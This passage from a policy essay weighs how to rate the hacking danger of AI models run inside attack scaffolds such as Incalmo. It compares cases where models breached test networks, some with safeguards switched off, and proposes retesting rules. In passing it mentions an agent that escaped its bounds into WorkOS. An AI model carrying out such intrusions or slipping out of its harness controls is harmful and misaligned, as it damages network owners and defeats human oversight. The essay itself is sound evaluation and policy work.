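The scaffold gain is 85 points in both of the top two rows, but restricting the model would do much good only in the second. A regulator who measured only the scaffold gain would miss that difference. One who measured only the model contribution would see 85 points in both of the middle rows and miss that the attacker needs a special scaffold in one of them and can use almost any loop in the other.

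A definition also needs the success rate itself, because both differences are zero whether every system fails or every system succeeds. The differences help to explain a danger and choose a response, but they don't measure its size.

Model contribution resembles what Narayanan and Kapoor call marginal risk, the risk a model adds beyond existing models and non-AI technology. They reported in 2024 that open models added little risk in the automated discovery of software flaws. That finding is too old to apply to models like Astra, but the comparison is still useful.

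Singer and colleagues did not measure how much the model contributes to Incalmo's performance. They tested Caldera, a non-AI attack program with more than 1,000 actions, but only as a separate system. It made little progress and often attacked its own machine. Caldera had neither Incalmo's reliable actions nor its record of the network, so we can't infer from these results how well a non-AI program would do inside Incalmo.

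Such a program might do well. Incalmo already includes software that searches for possible attack routes and can recommend the next step. In many trials, the model didn't request more routes when it could have, and sometimes it stopped after taking a single asset. On the three networks where Incalmo failed, the model didn't seem to account for the fact that a scan from inside the network could reveal different machines. A simple program could follow every recommendation and rescan after each break-in. It might even beat some of the models, in which case using those models would make the system worse. But its programmers would have to anticipate problems that a language model can solve as they arise, so the comparison needs an experiment.

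### Three cases

Whether the definition applies to the model or to the scaffolded system matters most for weak models in strong scaffolds. A definition might count a system as hazardous if it can take something valuable from a multi-host test network at least once in five attempts, which is a low bar but close to the measure Singer and colleagues used.

| | Haiku 3.5 with Incalmo | Sonnet 4.5 with standard tools | GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy |
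|---|---|---|---|
| Result | Copied every database on the Equifax network | 2 of 5 trials on the Equifax network | 12 of 12 runs |
| Scaffold gain | Probably large | None as tested; at most 60 points from Incalmo | Unknown, with no room for a further gain |
| Model contribution | Unknown | Probably most of the 40% success rate | Probably almost all of the success rate |
| Is the bare model hazardous? | Probably not | Yes | Yes, if AISI used a simple scaffold |
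| Is the product hazardous? | Yes, if it includes the programming interface | Unclear | Unclear, because AISI turned off the safeguards |
| Is the best available system hazardous? | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Haiku 3.5 is a small, older Anthropic model. Singer and colleagues did not publish a result for it with a plain shell, but the larger Sonnet 3.5 never found the target machines with one, so Haiku would probably have failed too. Haiku would therefore fall outside the definition if it were rated with only a plain shell, but if it were rated as part of the best available system, it would be in the same category as far more capable models.

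That second verdict describes the attacker correctly but may attribute too much of the danger to the model. Each of the ten models that Singer and colleagues tried in Incalmo succeeded on six to nine of ten representative networks, so an attacker who lost access to Haiku could have switched to any of the other nine. If an ordinary program also did well in a model's place, the main danger would come from Incalmo and the unpatched networks it attacks.

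Sonnet 4.5's bare and best-available ratings are the same on the Equifax network, where it needed no special scaffold. They would differ on the five other ranges where it couldn't make meaningful progress without Incalmo. A single yes or no would hide this dependence on the network. Its model contribution is probably large with standard tools, because they include no planner that could have carried out the attack in its place. Caldera, the closest thing to such a planner, failed on Singer and colleagues' version of the Equifax network.

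GPT-6.2 Astra is the clearest case for restricting a model. It succeeded in every run on Zero Energy, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every run. If both models used the same scaffold, the scaffold can't explain the difference. AISI didn't report a test with a non-AI planner, but it is hard to see how a program with fixed rules could have invented techniques for a network with no planted route.

The dispute over Astra is about the product. AISI's result with the safeguards off applies most directly to OpenAI, anyone OpenAI trusts with the unrestricted model, and anyone who steals it. If an open model catches up, the result could apply to almost everyone, so a rating of the product with its safeguards on might be lower today but wrong within a year.

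### A combined rule

A definition could apply to the model but require every rating to specify the scaffold, budget and attacker. Developers would test the model with a minimal loop, to allow comparisons, and with the best scaffold the specified attacker could obtain. The higher result would determine the hazard rating, and developers would test again when a better scaffold appeared. The EU Code of Practice already contains most of these elements, but it does not require the minimal-loop test or a measure of the model's contribution.

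If a regulator had applied this rule before Incalmo was published, it would probably have cleared Haiku 3.5 at first. Incalmo's release would then have triggered a retest, which Haiku would have failed. Before restricting the model, the regulator would ask for the missing experiment with an ordinary program. For Sonnet 4.5, the rule would require the result with Incalmo that Anthropic left out of its Equifax comparison, and preferably more than five trials. For GPT-6.2 Astra, success with almost any scaffold would be enough for a high rating, and the statement about the attacker would make clear that the test began inside the network with safeguards off.

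Naming the attacker is harder than naming the scaffold, because a developer could choose a weak attacker. A regulator could prevent this by requiring the same few attackers every time, such as a lone criminal, an organised group and an intelligence service. The developer would also have to say whether each attacker has a hosted account or the model's weights. Each model would then have several results. Reporting them separately would be more honest than averaging them, and each result could trigger different protections.

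The token budget should grow with the length of the attack. The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents* reports AISI's estimates that an agent needs millions of tokens for a task that takes a human an hour, and billions for one that takes a week. A fixed limit of 100 million tokens could make a model look incapable of a week-long intrusion when it had only run out. The Artex certificate campaign showed that even a criminal could afford more than that.

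Retesting need not be prohibitively expensive. Singer and colleagues calculate that running nine systems with ten models on 40 networks, five times each, could cost $270,000 and take 937 days. Testing one new scaffold with ten models on ten networks, five times each, would take only 500 trials. At the same maximum cost and length per trial, those would cost up to $7,500 and take up to 26 days, or less time if several trials run at once. A range as hard as Zero Energy would cost much more per run, at $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra's median run, so a regulator could reserve it for models that do well on the cheaper networks.

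The rule still needs a specific trigger. "When scaffolds improve" is too vague, because people publish new scaffolds constantly and most add little. A public testing body could run promising ones on a fixed set of private networks and require a full retest only when one raises the success rate by a stated amount. Testing public scaffolds is worthwhile even though it would miss those that attackers keep private, but that gap is a good reason to keep a safety margin, especially for open-weight models.

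A combined rule would also be more complicated than a training-computation threshold, which a company can check without running test attacks. Computation is still a reasonable first filter for deciding which models need testing, as long as nobody treats a model below the threshold as safe in every scaffold.

### When someone else's scaffold changes the result

The combined rule identifies when a rating is out of date, but someone then has to act on it. Whoever built the new scaffold caused the change without altering the model. The model's developer may never have heard of the scaffold, and the companies hosting the model may be separate from both. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that responsibility for misuse is "extremely messy" once safety is no longer a property of the model alone.

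Researchers who publish scaffolds have mostly handled the problem informally. Singer and colleagues told the leading model providers about their results so the providers could monitor for such attacks and add safeguards. They then published the code, arguing that similar tools have historically helped defenders more than attackers. Happe and Cito argue that Cochise is too simple to add much offensive capability, and that criminals usually prefer ready-made tools to research code. They also point out that model providers increasingly restrict who can use their strongest models.

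Artex complicates both arguments, because attackers adopted a tool that its developer had written for defenders, and others already had copies by the time the code was withdrawn. A duty to notify model providers and a public testing body before publication would therefore be more useful than a duty to withdraw the code afterwards, and it would require little work from developers. Requiring permission to publish would be much harder to justify, since it would obstruct defenders while attackers shared their tools privately.

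Scaffold authors can also build in some protection. Happe and Cito note that every action passes through the harness, so it can log actions, block some or wait for a person's approval. These controls could prevent accidents like the Artex agent's escape into WorkOS, but they would do little against a criminal, who can delete them from a downloaded copy.

The main duty to retest should fall on the model's developer, who knows the model best and profits from it. The public body could publish the trigger and set a deadline, which is missing from OpenAI's promise to reassess "as needed". Outside testers should check the result, because a developer that has already released a model has a strong incentive to find that nothing has changed.

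The response to a failed retest should depend on the model contribution and on how easily an attacker could switch models. If the contribution is large and few other models can replace it, as was probably true of Astra in late 2026, restricting access could prevent a lot of harm. If ten models work about equally well in the scaffold, a restriction by one company would mostly send attackers to its competitors, so a regulator would have to act on all of them together. If an ordinary program works almost as well as the model, effort should go into fixing the flaws that the scaffold exploits, not into restricting models. Haigh advises organisations to patch within hours rather than days, which would make much of the expertise in a scaffold like Incalmo useless.

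Developers of open-weight models can do far less after a failed retest. They can warn people and withhold the next version, but they can't change the copies already in use. Narayanan and Kapoor propose that anyone who hosts a model, open or closed, should have to monitor for misuse and report it. That would cover companies that rent out access to open models, but not an attacker running a model on private hardware. For open-weight models, the most important decision therefore comes before release.
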